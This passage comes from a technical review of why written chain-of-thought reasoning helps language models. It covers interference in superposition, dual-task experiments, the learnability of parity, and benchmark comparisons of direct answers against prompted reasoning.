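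Training can still favour this kind of sharing, because most features are rare. Suppose two features each occur in 10% of inputs, independently, and the network has only one dimension for them. If it stores one and ignores the other, it is wrong about the second feature 10% of the time. If it stores them as opposite directions, it makes mistakes only when both occur, 1% of the time. Sharing works well as long as the features seldom occur together, but a model that works on several parts of a problem at once needs many features at the same time.

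In a large model the overlaps are small but numerous. Random directions in $m$ dimensions have an average squared overlap of about $1/m$, so $k$ active features of strength 1 produce noise with a typical size of $\sqrt{k/m}$. If a model stores 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions and counts a feature as present when its reading exceeds ½, then with 25 active features the typical noise is 0.08 and false detections almost never happen. With 50 active features the noise is 0.11, and about one input in three produces a false detection. With 100 it is 0.16, and a typical input produces about 70. Trained models don't use random directions, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how sharply false detections can increase as more features become active. If four positions each held 25 of the 100 features, false detections would almost disappear, which is the benefit the interference-avoidance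 account attributes to extra positions.

A guarantee for every possible combination of active features requires a larger width. Shi and colleagues report that, for a single linear readout, this width grows almost with the square of $k$, so doubling the number of active features requires about four times the width. Decoders that search for the sparsest explanation of the vector need a width only roughly proportional to $k$. But they solve an optimization problem for each input, and a transformer layer may not be able to do anything equivalent.

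### Computing takes more room than storing

A model also has to combine the features it has stored. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) compares how many neurons a network needs to store features with how many it needs to compute new ones, such as the AND of two features. When few features are active at a time, the number of features that $n$ neurons can store grows exponentially with $n$. A network that can be set up to compute any chosen list of $m$ ANDs, with a fixed number of layers and of bits per weight, needs on the order of $\sqrt{m \log m}$ neurons. Leaving out constants, storing a million features takes about 20 neurons, while computing a million ANDs takes about 4,500. This bound applies to a network that must be able to handle every such list, and Shi and colleagues point out that one particular list may need far fewer neurons.

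A network can compute the AND of every pair of inputs using neurons that each serve many pairs, instead of one neuron per pair. In the design from *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), each neuron receives a random group of inputs and fires when at least two of them are active. To check a particular pair, the network averages the outputs of all the neurons whose groups contain both inputs. Other active inputs sometimes set off the same neurons, which adds noise. This is rare when few inputs are active but becomes common as the number grows.

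Small errors also build up when one such layer feeds the next. According to Shi and colleagues, the design for longer computations therefore follows each computing layer with a layer that only corrects errors, which doubles the number of layers. Interference can use up serial depth, which makes the two accounts harder to separate. Writing a result as a token also corrects errors.

These designs show what is possible, but their mathematics doesn't give a practical estimate of how large a network must be. One of the bounds comes to about 25 billion neurons for a million inputs, before constant factors are included. It is also unclear how readily training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over a network with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs. Braun and colleagues found in 2025 that it did better than a network that handles 50 inputs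 perfectly and ignores the rest. A year later, Bhagat and colleagues traced this advantage to the set-up, which had mixed the inputs together, and found that the advantage disappeared without the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then changed the training objective to penalize large errors more heavily. Their network learned to share neurons among inputs, with each input using five to seven neurons and each neuron serving ten to twelve inputs. So trained networks can compute in superposition, but whether they do depends on the training objective.

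### Why people do tasks one at a time

Cognitive scientists developed a version of this argument before large language models existed. People can walk and talk at the same time, but they cannot do two sums in their heads at once, even when neither sum depends on the other. A traditional explanation is that a single central mechanism in the mind handles one demanding task at a time. Sebastian Musslick, Jonathan Cohen and their colleagues at Princeton have argued instead that the tasks conflict because they share representations.

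Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, describe two extreme designs for a network. Suppose the input is a coloured shape, and the network can output either the colour or the shape, in either speech or typing, which makes four tasks. In one design, the tasks share hidden units. One set of units represents colour, another represents shape, and both sets connect to both outputs. To output the colour in speech, the network activates the colour units and the speech output. But to output the colour in speech and the shape in typing at the same time, it has to activate both sets of units and both outputs, so the colour also reaches the typing output and the shape also reaches the speech output.

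*A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking* (2016) represents a network as a graph, with a line from each input to every output it connects to. In general, a set of tasks can run together only if no two of them share an input or an output and no line joins the input of one to the output of another. In the economical network above, the largest such set contains one task. According to Sagiv and colleagues, even modest overlap sharply limits the number of tasks that can run together, and enlarging the network hardly raises that limit.

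The other design gives each task its own hidden units. This removes the conflict, but the network needs four sets of units instead of two and learns more slowly because the tasks no longer benefit from each other's training. Sagiv and colleagues modelled a rational learner that has to choose between the designs and loses some reward whenever it does tasks one after another. In a wide range of settings, the learner chose shared representations because it gained more by learning quickly than it lost by working serially. If this is right, people work through some problems step by step even though the steps don't depend on one another.

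Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, tested the idea in a deep network that controlled a simulated drone. The network received a GPS position and a camera image, and had to give an object's location or type from either one. They varied the share of hidden units that the tasks shared. More sharing led to faster learning but more errors when the network did two tasks in one pass. Some errors remained even with no shared units, so sharing was not the only cause. Training the network on two tasks at once made their representations more separate and reduced the errors, but slowed learning. This interference therefore depends on training, and a model that often had to do two tasks in one pass could learn to avoid it.

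Tasks interfere when a network does them together, since a single network can learn many tasks that it does at different times. Agarwala, Das and colleagues (2021) proved in *One Network Fits All?* that a two-layer network can learn a large family of unrelated tasks with standard training when each input indicates which task to do, although some ways of indicating the task require more data.

Ravi and colleagues mention in a footnote that running each task on a separate copy of the network would avoid the conflict, but they dismiss this as wasteful. A transformer does something very similar at every token position, because it applies the same weights to a different vector. This analogy is probably the best argument for the interference-avoidance account, because it suggests that a model can keep the efficiency of shared representations and still do several things at once, as long as it does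 them at different positions.

### Separate positions are not always enough

Models that process images make mistakes that fit this theory. A person who glances at a red square and a blue circle may remember a red circle. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) says such errors occur because the same "red" and "circle" features are reused for many objects. Processing the objects together mixes up their features, and the more features two objects share, the worse the confusion. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) gives the same explanation for failures on scenes with several objects, and notes that human vision avoids the problem by attending to one object at a time.

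However, these models already give different parts of an image their own positions. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) examined Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, as it searched images for a target object, and traced its errors to interference in attention between objects with overlapping representations. Keeping results at separate positions therefore shifts part of the problem to retrieval, because the position that produces the answer still has to retrieve the right results and can retrieve similar ones by mistake.

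Results on extra positions without any text are also ambiguous. The *Thoughtbubbles* model can copy an activation vector partway through its layers and process the copies in parallel. With 1.9 billion parameters and the same amount of training text, it predicted new text clearly better than an ordinary transformer (perplexity 12.1 against 15.0, where lower is better). On the school word problems of GSM8K, where both models wrote out their reasoning, it scored almost the same (32.1% against 31.5%). The copies provide additional computation and memory as well as separate space, so the better predictions don't show that interference was limiting the ordinary transformer.

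### Counting while doing something else

The most direct test is to give a language model two unrelated tasks at once. Dai and Fan (2026) did this with counting in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*. They showed models a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas between, and asked how many there were. Accuracy stayed near perfect up to some length and then collapsed. They defined a model's *counting capacity* as the length at which the exact answer is no longer its usual answer.

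Dai and Fan then placed a second task before the row. In one version, the model had to follow a chain of links from word to word. In two others, it had to apply a rule to a row or a grid of digits and report how many cells then held a certain digit. They used two controls to check whether extra text alone reduces counting capacity. One was a grid of matched length with its answer printed in the prompt, and the other was a passage with an easy reading question. They repeated every condition five times in two models. The table gives the average counting capacity, with its ratio to counting alone in brackets.

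| Second task | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 357 | 95 |
| Printed answer (control) | 324 (0.91) | 88 (0.93) |
| Reading question (control) | 367 (1.03) | 85 (0.90) |
| Chain of links | 332 (0.93) | 63 (0.67) |
| Rule on a row | 387 (1.08) | 87 (0.92) |
| Rule on a grid | 291 (0.81) | 84 (0.89) |

The only clear result is that the chain of links reduced Claude Sonnet 5's capacity by a third, even though the model followed the chain correctly every time. The values were between 62 and 64 in all five runs. The grid rule lowered Gemini's capacity to 81%, but the runs varied too much to distinguish this drop from the effect of the matched-length control (p = 0.24).

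In single runs, the row rule appeared to cut capacity by 36% in Gemini and 28% in Claude. Both effects disappeared when Dai and Fan ran the condition five times. They also tested three open models, but these solved at most 7% of the rule and grid problems when answering immediately, so those conditions didn't impose a real second task. In two of the three models, the controls alone reduced counting capacity, in one case to about half.

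The pattern also doesn't fit well with the cognitive theory, which predicts more interference between tasks that share more. The two rule tasks end in a count, as the main task does, but the only clear interference came from the chain of links, which involves no counting. Dai and Fan conclude that their evidence for a shared capacity is limited to one of the second tasks for each model, and that other kinds of interference could explain it.

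The two tasks also did not have to share a forward pass, because the models answered the second task before giving the count, and in some conditions they wrote reasoning too. When the grid rule accompanied the count, Claude Sonnet 5 typically used about 800 reasoning tokens and still got the grid wrong in 35% of cases.

Another of Dai and Fan's results counts against the simplest form of the interference-avoidance account, in which any additional positions should help. They compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on, but the median change in counting capacity was zero. Counting may be unusual, though. When the items are identical, a model that writes "40 so far" cannot easily find the fortieth item again.

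### Arithmetic in the middle of a sentence

In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) combined two tasks more tightly by inserting sums between the words of a sentence, so that it began like "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". They then asked who had done what. Some sentences were plausible and others absurd, such as one in which a cocktail blends a bartender. A reader under strain tends to assume the plausible meaning and misread the absurd sentences.

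Models received each sentence without sums, with sums to ignore, and with sums to solve. Comparing the last two separates the effect of a second task from the effect of cluttered text. In GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, solving the sums widened the accuracy gap between plausible and absurd sentences more than ignoring them did, though o3-mini and o4-mini stayed near 100% accuracy throughout. In GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3, solving the sums was not clearly different from ignoring them, so the clutter explains most of the harm. Emura and Sugawara also tested people, whose accuracy gap widened from 2.5 percentage points without sums to 6.4 with sums to solve, but only 14 participants remained after screening.

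This test has the same weakness as the counting experiment. The models solved the sums before answering the question, so the two answers did not have to come from one forward pass. The result is fair evidence that a second task can disturb some models, though it is weak evidence about what happens inside a single activation vector.

### Two moral judgements in one question

An older example at first looked like strong evidence for interference. MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 academic and professional subjects, includes a task called Moral Scenarios. Each question describes two unrelated actions, such as wearing a fake moustache to a costume party and watering a neighbour's lawn for pay. The model picks one of four letters, which stand for "wrong, wrong", "wrong, not wrong" and so on. In 2023, models were 37% more accurate when asked about each action in a separate question.

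Part of such a gap appears even without interference. A model that judges 80% of single actions correctly will get both right in 64% of pairs if its errors are independent. Guessing succeeds half the time on single actions but only a quarter of the time on pairs.

In follow-up tests on two models, most of the accuracy gap between pairs and single actions came from the answer format. When GPT-3.5 Turbo could give a short verdict on each action instead of a letter, it did as well on pairs as on single actions. With the same change, Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, recovered 63% of its lost accuracy. When the models had to answer with a letter but first wrote a verdict on each action, accuracy fell only slightly. In GPT-4, the gap seemed to have disappeared. The tests were small, but they make it unlikely that the presence of two scenarios alone caused most of the difficulty.

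However, they do not rule out interference. To choose a letter, the model has to reach both verdicts and then find the option that matches them, which adds a dependent step. Short verdicts remove that step, so the improvement fits the step-communication account. But they also let the model produce the two verdicts at different positions, so the improvement is equally consistent with the interference-avoidance account.

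### A test that could separate the accounts

A better experiment would vary the dependence between steps and the number of positions separately. One task would be a dependent chain, such as a series of shuffles of five objects that is too long for the model to follow without writing. The other would be three independent sums with one joint answer, such as how many of 27 + 24, 18 + 31 and 36 + 16 are greater than 50. The sums are 51, 49 and 52, so the answer is 2. The task needs a joint answer because a model that listed the three results would already be computing them at separate positions.

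The model would do both tasks under four conditions: answering directly, after a row of dots, after ordinary written steps, and after written steps that cannot attend to one another. In the last condition, a mask would block attention between the steps in every layer, but each step could still attend to the question, and the final answer could attend to every step. The experimenters would have to train the model under each condition, because an unfamiliar mask or row of dots could hurt performance for reasons unrelated to either account.

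The table shows what each account predicts in its pure form. Gains are relative to a direct answer.

| Task and condition | Step-communication | Interference-avoidance | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, direct answer | Fails | Fails | Fails unless training finds a direct method |
| Chain, dots | No gain | Some gain | Little gain |
| Chain, written steps | Large gain | Gain | Large gain |
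| Chain, separated steps | Gain disappears | Some gain remains | Gain mostly disappears |
| Sums, direct answer | As accurate as the single sums allow | Less accurate than the single sums allow | Depends on practice with direct answers |
| Sums, dots | No gain | Gain | Little gain |
| Sums, written steps | Little or no gain | Gain | Gain if written sums are more familiar |
| Sums, separated steps | Same as ordinary steps | Same as ordinary steps | Same as ordinary steps |

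The sums provide the clearest evidence about interference. If the model gets each sum right 98% of the time when it appears alone, it should get all three right about 94% of the time without interference. Accuracy well below that when the model answers directly would suggest that the sums disturb one another. Written steps would then help under both the interference and learnability accounts, so the dots are needed to tell the two apart. Failure with dots is less informative than success, because the model may not learn to use them.

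Results on the chain need more careful interpretation, because a separated step can still recompute earlier results from the question. In (7 + 5) × 3 − 4, a step without access to the written 12 or 36 can recompute both and still get 32. A gain that remains after separation on such a short chain would therefore not show that earlier results are unnecessary. With shuffles, the experimenters can check for recomputation by asking the model directly for the arrangement after the first shuffle, after the second, and so on. If a separated step can only recompute, it should be about as accurate as a direct answer to a series of the same length, and should fail at about the same point.

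## Parity, a parallelizable task on which written steps still help

*Parity*, the task of saying whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, looks like the dependent chain in the experiment above, but it doesn't have to be computed one step after another. People usually solve it one bit at a time, which may be why writers often cite it as a serial task. But parity lies in TC⁰, so a circuit of fixed depth can compute it at any length. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) points out that a chain of thought still helps on parity. A lack of serial depth therefore can't explain the benefit.

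### Two ways to find the parity of eight bits

Take the string 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1. One method is to keep a running total, which is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. If $x_i$ is the $i$-th bit and $y_i$ the total after it, the rule is

$$y_i = y_{i-1} \oplus x_i$$

where $\oplus$ ("exclusive or") gives 1 when its two bits differ and 0 when they are the same. The total starts at 0.

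| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Running total | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last total is 1, so the number of ones is odd. Each total needs the one before it.

The other method is to count the ones and then test whether the count is odd. Attention that gives all eight positions equal weight returns their average, 5/8, which corresponds to a count of 5. The small network in the same layer can then compare the count $c$ with every threshold at once:

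$$\text{parity} = [c \ge 1] - [c \ge 2] + [c \ge 3] - [c \ge 4] + \dots$$

Each bracket is 1 if its comparison holds and 0 if not, so a count of 5 gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Because no comparison depends on the result of another, a longer string needs no more layers, only a wider network and numbers with enough digits to distinguish neighbouring counts.

The direct method depends on averaging. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) recounts a proof from 2020 that a transformer of fixed depth cannot compute parity if each attention head attends to only one position. Ordinary attention can average over many positions, and researchers have since built transformers by hand that compute parity, though such solutions are much harder to find by training.

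### Every bit matters

One reason is that every bit matters. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, measure this with a function's *average sensitivity*, the number of single-bit flips that change the answer, averaged over all inputs of length $n$:

$$as_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_x \#\{\, i : f(x \text{ with bit } i \text{ flipped}) \neq f(x) \,\}$$

In the example, flipping any of the eight bits changes the count to 4 or 6, so the answer becomes "even". Parity therefore has an average sensitivity of $n$, the highest possible. Transformers learn the majority function well, which is true when more than half the bits are ones, and its average sensitivity grows only as $\sqrt{n}$.

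When attention averages $n$ bits, flipping one of them moves the average by only $1/n$. To turn such a small change into the opposite answer, the rest of the model has to amplify it, either with large weights or in the normalization steps that rescale the activations. That also amplifies any small error in the weights. Hahn and Rofin prove a version of this for *sharpness*, which is the average squared change in the model's output after a tiny random change to all its weights. For long inputs and a wide model with outputs of +1 and −1,

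$$\text{sharpness} \gtrsim \frac{as_n(f)}{n}$$

For parity the right side is 1, as large as if the changed model always gave 0. Good solutions are therefore isolated points in the space of possible weights, which makes them hard to reach by gradient descent, a method that improves a model through many small adjustments. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) traces part of the problem to the test for oddness, because a function that alternates between high and low each time the count rises by one causes the loss to curve more sharply around the solution.

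Hahn and Rofin trained models on strings of 4 to 30 bits. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with length. For three less sensitive functions, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In 39 successful runs on 25 bits, the loss dropped suddenly just as sharpness shot up. So training can find a direct solution at these lengths. However, Hahn and Rofin discarded runs that did not converge, so their curves do not show how often training succeeds. The theorem applies to very long inputs and describes the region around a solution, not the path training takes. It also covers transformers that attend in both directions, whereas most language models attend only backwards.

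### No partial credit

In a harder version of the task, the answer is the parity of only $k$ of the $n$ input bits, at secret positions that stay the same in every example. If four bits out of 30 count, a model that has identified three of them is still right only half the time, because the fourth is as likely to be 1 as 0, so its accuracy doesn't show that it is close.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, explain what this does to the gradient, the signal that tells training how to adjust the weights. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs. Averaged over inputs, the gradient therefore hardly depends on which positions are the secret ones:

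$$\text{variance of the gradient across targets} \le \frac{F^2}{|H|}$$

Here $F$ is a bound on the size of the model's own gradients and $|H|$ is the number of possible sets of positions. There are about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ ways to choose 32 bits out of 64, so the informative part of the gradient is typically less than a billionth of $F$, and a little noise can hide it. Kim and Suzuki extend this to training on a limited number of examples, proving that no method that relies on slightly inaccurate gradients of the error in the final answer can learn the task within a certain number of steps. The proof allows the inaccuracies to take the most damaging form, which real rounding errors may not. The examples do contain enough information to learn the task, since Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook way to solve linear equations, can recover the positions from a number of examples roughly proportional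 to the number of bits.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) generalize the idea in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* They define a task's *globality degree* as the smallest number of input tokens that, together with the counts of each token in the input, carry noticeable information about the answer. They conjecture that a transformer trained from random weights can efficiently learn to beat chance on a task only if this number stays fixed as inputs grow, and they prove that high globality prevents learning in one task about cycles in a graph. The parity of $k$ hidden bits has globality degree $k$ if $k$ is at most half the input length. But if every bit counts, the number of ones already determines the answer. Even the parity of 29 bits out of 30 is fairly easy in this sense, because the model only has to find the one bit to leave out.

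High sensitivity and a lack of partial credit are therefore different obstacles:

| Task | Flips that change the answer | Bits needed for a clue, besides the count of ones |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 100 bits | 100 | 0 |
| Parity of a hidden 50 out of 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Parity of a hidden 3 out of 100 | 3 | 3 |
| One step of a running total | 2 | 2 |

Most theorems about learning parity concern hidden positions. They do not establish that ordinary parity, in which all bits count, is equally hard.

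### What running totals change

Writing down running totals removes both obstacles. Each new total depends only on the previous total and the next bit, so one function of $n$ bits becomes $n$ functions of two bits. Hahn and Rofin prove that the sensitivity of each step stays bounded however long the string is, and in their experiment with a scratchpad, sharpness was still low at a length of about 300.

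When the positions are hidden, the running totals also give the model feedback on each one. If one total is 1 and the next is 0, the bit added between them must have been a 1. Over many examples, only one position fits this pattern every time, so the model can find the hidden positions one by one. For four hidden positions out of 30, it needs four searches among 30 positions, whereas a model trained only on final answers has to find the right one of 27,405 combinations.

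A one-layer transformer can represent the direct solution to hidden parity by averaging the secret bits and testing the count, as above. But *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the model trains on answers alone, the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with $k$. The paper also proves that a number roughly proportional to $n$ is enough when the training data includes the running totals. The exponential bound assumes that the model sees each example at most a fixed number of times and has too few weights to store much about past examples.

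The experiments used standard transformers, with fresh examples at every training step and a limit of ten million examples. Without a chain, the number of examples needed on 30-bit strings grew exponentially as the number of secret bits increased from one to four. On 100-bit strings, a model with one layer and one attention head exceeded the limit at four secret bits. With running totals, the same model learned every case tested, from 20 secret bits to all 100.

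Repetition made direct answers much easier to learn. On 20-bit strings with six secret bits, Wen and colleagues trained models for a thousand passes over the same 10,000 examples. Almost all the models reached perfect accuracy on new strings without written steps, though a model that wrote running totals needed only five passes. A four-layer model also succeeded with 50,000 examples but failed with a million. Kim and Suzuki's analysis suggests that repetition helps because, in a small sample, the parities of different sets of positions no longer agree on exactly half the examples, so the gradient keeps some information about the right set. Whether a model of a given depth learns the direct solution can thus depend on how much its training examples repeat.

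Kim and Suzuki arranged the steps as a tree instead of a running total. The model finds the parity of pairs of bits, then of pairs of results, and so on. For the string above, the four pairs give 1 0 1 1, the next round gives 1 0, and the last gives 1. Their experiments used 64-bit strings with 8, 16 or 32 secret bits. All the models had one layer and could feed their own results back in, as numbers rather than as tokens. They differed in what the training provided:

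- One model was trained only on the final answer. It learned nothing.
- Another had the correct intermediate results as targets but calculated each step from its own earlier output. It improved on the early steps, but its errors spread, and it never answered better than chance.
- A third also received the correct earlier results as input during training, and solved the task.
- A fourth worked from its own output, but a filter blocked later steps until the earlier ones had become informative. It solved the task too.

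The model that learned nothing is the most informative for comparing the explanations. With 32 secret bits, it ran 31 times in sequence, which gave it plenty of serial depth, and it had a separate position for each intermediate result. Neither helped without guidance on what to write in those positions. The model is highly simplified, but Abbe and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for their graph task. They proved that room to write doesn't help a model trained from random weights if training gives no direct feedback on what it writes.

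The order of the steps also affects learning. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) trained transformers to find the parity of a secret subset of the bits in 100-bit strings. The written steps were running totals that added the secret bits either in one fixed order or in an order that varied between examples. The number of examples needed hardly depended on the number of secret bits when the order was fixed, but grew almost in proportion to it when the order varied. Every order leads to the right answer through steps that build on one another, so the step-communication account doesn't explain this difference.

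Running totals also help models handle strings longer than those they were trained on, within limits. Abbe and colleagues trained a model on strings of up to 30 bits, in a format where each step could use only the question and the latest state. The model then handled strings of up to 50 or 55 bits, depending on the run.

### Why one layer was enough for Li and colleagues

These results seem to conflict with a finding by Li and colleagues. In the study that also tested shuffles and circuits, they trained transformers to compute parity (the sum of the bits modulo 2) and found that one layer was enough without chain-of-thought. They describe the task as easy because attention can average the bits and the rest of the layer can use that average to compute the remainder modulo 2.

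The biggest difference is that in their version of the task every bit counts, so the model has no secret positions to find. Attention that weights all positions equally suits this task, and an untrained model tends to start near it. Wen and colleagues, and Kim and Suzuki, studied parity over hidden positions, where the main difficulty is learning which positions to attend to.

Each model also had plenty of training data, with 64 million fresh examples. Two settings had no chain, and the more successful one labelled every position with the running parity. The first label is then the first bit and the second is the parity of the first two bits, so the model gets easy cases along with the hard ones.

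The remaining difference is string length. Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each length, so none had to generalize to longer strings, and they note that their strings were short enough for 16-bit numbers to hold the count. Hahn and Rofin's theorem describes what happens as strings grow without limit. One layer is therefore enough to represent parity, and training can find the solution on fairly short strings with good labels, but a model trained on ordinary text may not have found it.

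### The learnability account

According to the learnability account, written steps help because each step is easy to learn from examples, while the direct function is hard to learn even when the model can represent it. If so, written steps should help most when the answer depends on many parts of the input at once and partial solutions receive no credit. Better labels, repeated examples or a gradual curriculum should also make direct answers more accurate without changing the model's depth.

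He and colleagues found a similar result with models trained on a task that combines shuffles of four objects with addition modulo 5. A shallow circuit can solve this task perfectly. Without a chain, their models reached only 25% accuracy on series of 128, the score a model would get by solving the part that can be computed by counting and guessing the rest.

If steps matter only for training, a model should be able to drop them afterwards. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that this is possible for hidden parity. A simplified one-layer transformer first learns to write the steps, then trains on progressively shorter chains until it gives the answer directly. The model has the zigzag test for oddness built in, so its training mostly has to find the right positions. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a similar result for a model with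 $\log_2 k$ layers, in a setting where training on answers alone fails. Nye and colleagues found no significant benefit from scratchpad training when they switched their addition models straight to direct answers, perhaps because they did not remove the steps gradually.

The strongest objection is that this account is about training, whereas many of the gains come from a prompt alone. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a question does not change the model's weights, so it cannot make anything easier to learn. But the model may have learned the individual steps during earlier training and not how to produce the answer directly, because ordinary text contains many short steps, such as 9 + 7 = 16, and few long problems followed immediately by their answers. The prompt could then lead the model to use the steps it has learned.

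This reply is plausible, but it adds a claim about the training data that none of the parity experiments test. The learnability account can explain why the model has no good direct method, but the step-communication account is still needed because, once the weights are fixed, the model has to read what it wrote to get from one short step to the next.

He and colleagues provide some evidence from models with no special training on the task. They described series of rotations in words to Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without a chain of thought, or with filler in its place, no model scored above 3% on either rotations that simply add up or rotations that need more depth as the series gets longer. The models therefore did not use the shallow solution that exists for the first kind. However, the prompts described what each rotation does to every possible orientation, so a model would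 have to notice that the rotations add up before it could use that solution.

### Using a result the task does not require

A model that writes running totals relies on them. At each written step, Wen and colleagues' one-layer model attended mainly to the next secret bit and combined it with the previous total, which was already the current token. In the eight-bit example, changing the fourth total from 1 to 0 would make the later totals 0 1 1 0 and the answer "even". The deletion test by He and colleagues included addition modulo 60, which is closely related to parity. Models that had learned to write running totals fell to chance accuracy when the chain was deleted, although models trained without a chain solved series of 128 numbers directly.

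The written totals carry information from one step to the next, as the step-communication account describes, even on tasks that don't require this. To find out whether a task itself needs communication between steps, researchers need to either prove that no shallow method exists or make a serious attempt to train a model to answer directly, using labels at every position, repeated examples and written steps that they gradually remove.

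## Which benchmark tasks gain from prompted reasoning

Researchers have mostly compared a model's accuracy when it answers immediately with the same model's accuracy when it reasons in writing first. For most benchmarks, nobody has proved that a shallow method is impossible or tried hard to train a model to do without written steps.

### Results published by 2024

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, looked for comparisons between direct answers and written reasoning in all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing. Of these, 516 mentioned chain of thought at least twice, and 110 contained usable results, which gave 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. Sprague and colleagues left out models fine-tuned to write reasoning, systems with external tools, and methods that call a model several times per question. When a paper included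 several prompts, they compared the best one for direct answers with the best one for written reasoning.

"To CoT or not to CoT?" sorted the tasks into 14 categories based on their descriptions, not on how well models did on them. Written reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Average accuracy across these three categories rose from 45.5% to 56.9%. Across all the others, which included commonsense questions, reading comprehension and text classification, it rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. These other tasks left room for improvement on average, so high scores without written reasoning cannot fully explain the small gain.

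Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it maps naturally onto an agreed formal system, such as arithmetic or first-order logic. Computing 12 × 4 is therefore symbolic, but working out where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day is not, because there is no standard formalism for it. Many tasks fall in between, such as the murder mysteries in the MuSR dataset, where the killer is the suspect who had a motive, the means and an opportunity. That rule is formal, but deciding whether someone had a motive takes common sense.

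### Fourteen models on twenty datasets

The published results came from many laboratories with different prompts, so Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests. They tested 14 models, from Llama 2 7B, released in 2023, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. All of them predate models trained to reason at length. The prompts in the main experiment contained no worked examples.

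| Category | Direct answer (%) | Written reasoning (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

"Soft reasoning" covers puzzles and texts in ordinary language that require more than a simple inference. The figure for mathematics is an underestimate because one of its four datasets is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The models scored about 24% on it with and without reasoning, no better than guessing. On the other three datasets, the average gain was 37 points. Qwen 2 7B had the largest gain, 67 points, on the school word problems of GSM8K.

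Adding worked examples to the prompt made little difference to which datasets gained from written reasoning. The exception was a MuSR task about assigning people to jobs. Written reasoning lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on this task from 55% to 49% without examples, but raised it from 54% to 90% with one example. Sprague and colleagues suggest that the example made a complicated final step clearer. A task can therefore appear not to benefit from written reasoning when the prompt doesn't make the necessary steps clear.

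### Questions with an equals sign

Reasoning raised the models' scores on MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional questions, by about three points on average. To predict which questions gained, Sprague and colleagues trained a classifier on the words of each question and of the model's reasoning, but it did no better than checking whether either text contained an equals sign.

About 10% of MMLU questions had an equals sign, and for the median model they accounted for about 62% of the total gain from chain-of-thought. On MMLU Pro, a harder version, about 40% of questions had an equals sign, and they accounted for 89% of the gain. The share on MMLU ranged from 10% for Llama 2 7B to 100% for Qwen 2 7B, so the paper's headline figure of "as much as 95%" is not typical. GPT-4o gained about 23 points on the MMLU questions with an equals sign and about 2 on the rest.

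The equals sign only partly explains which tasks gain from chain-of-thought. It may appear only in the model's reasoning, in which case nobody can check for it beforehand. It also indicates only that the model calculated something, not that it did several calculations in a fixed order, since "12 × 4 = 48" contains an equals sign but a single operation.

### Gains outside mathematics and logic

The published results included some large gains in other categories, but many of these tasks also involve calculation or deduction. The largest gains were on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks that are mostly algorithmic, arithmetical or logical. Moral Scenarios also showed a large gain, although much of its difficulty comes from its answer format. Reasoning also helped on CommitmentBank, a dataset about what speakers imply, and when models had to state how confident they were. These gains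 are harder to attribute to calculation, deduction or answer format.

In their own tests, Sprague and colleagues ran 14 models on 13 knowledge, commonsense and soft-reasoning datasets. Chain-of-thought gave a statistically significant gain in 59 of the 182 comparisons, even under a very strict threshold, and nearly half of these gains were on MMLU and MMLU Pro. Ten models gained significantly on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require unstated steps. To say whether Aristotle used a laptop, for example, a model has to know when he lived and when laptops appeared. The average gain on StrategyQA was 4 points, so reasoning can help outside mathematics and logic, but it usually helped these models much less there than on mathematical and logical tasks.

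### Planning and execution

Sprague and colleagues divide written reasoning on a symbolic problem into planning, which turns the question into a formal problem, and execution, which solves that problem. For example, one GSM8K question involves a report of 48 people that overstated the true number by 20%. A plan for it could be a short Python program that divides 48 by 1.2. The program doesn't contain the answer, 40, which comes from executing it.

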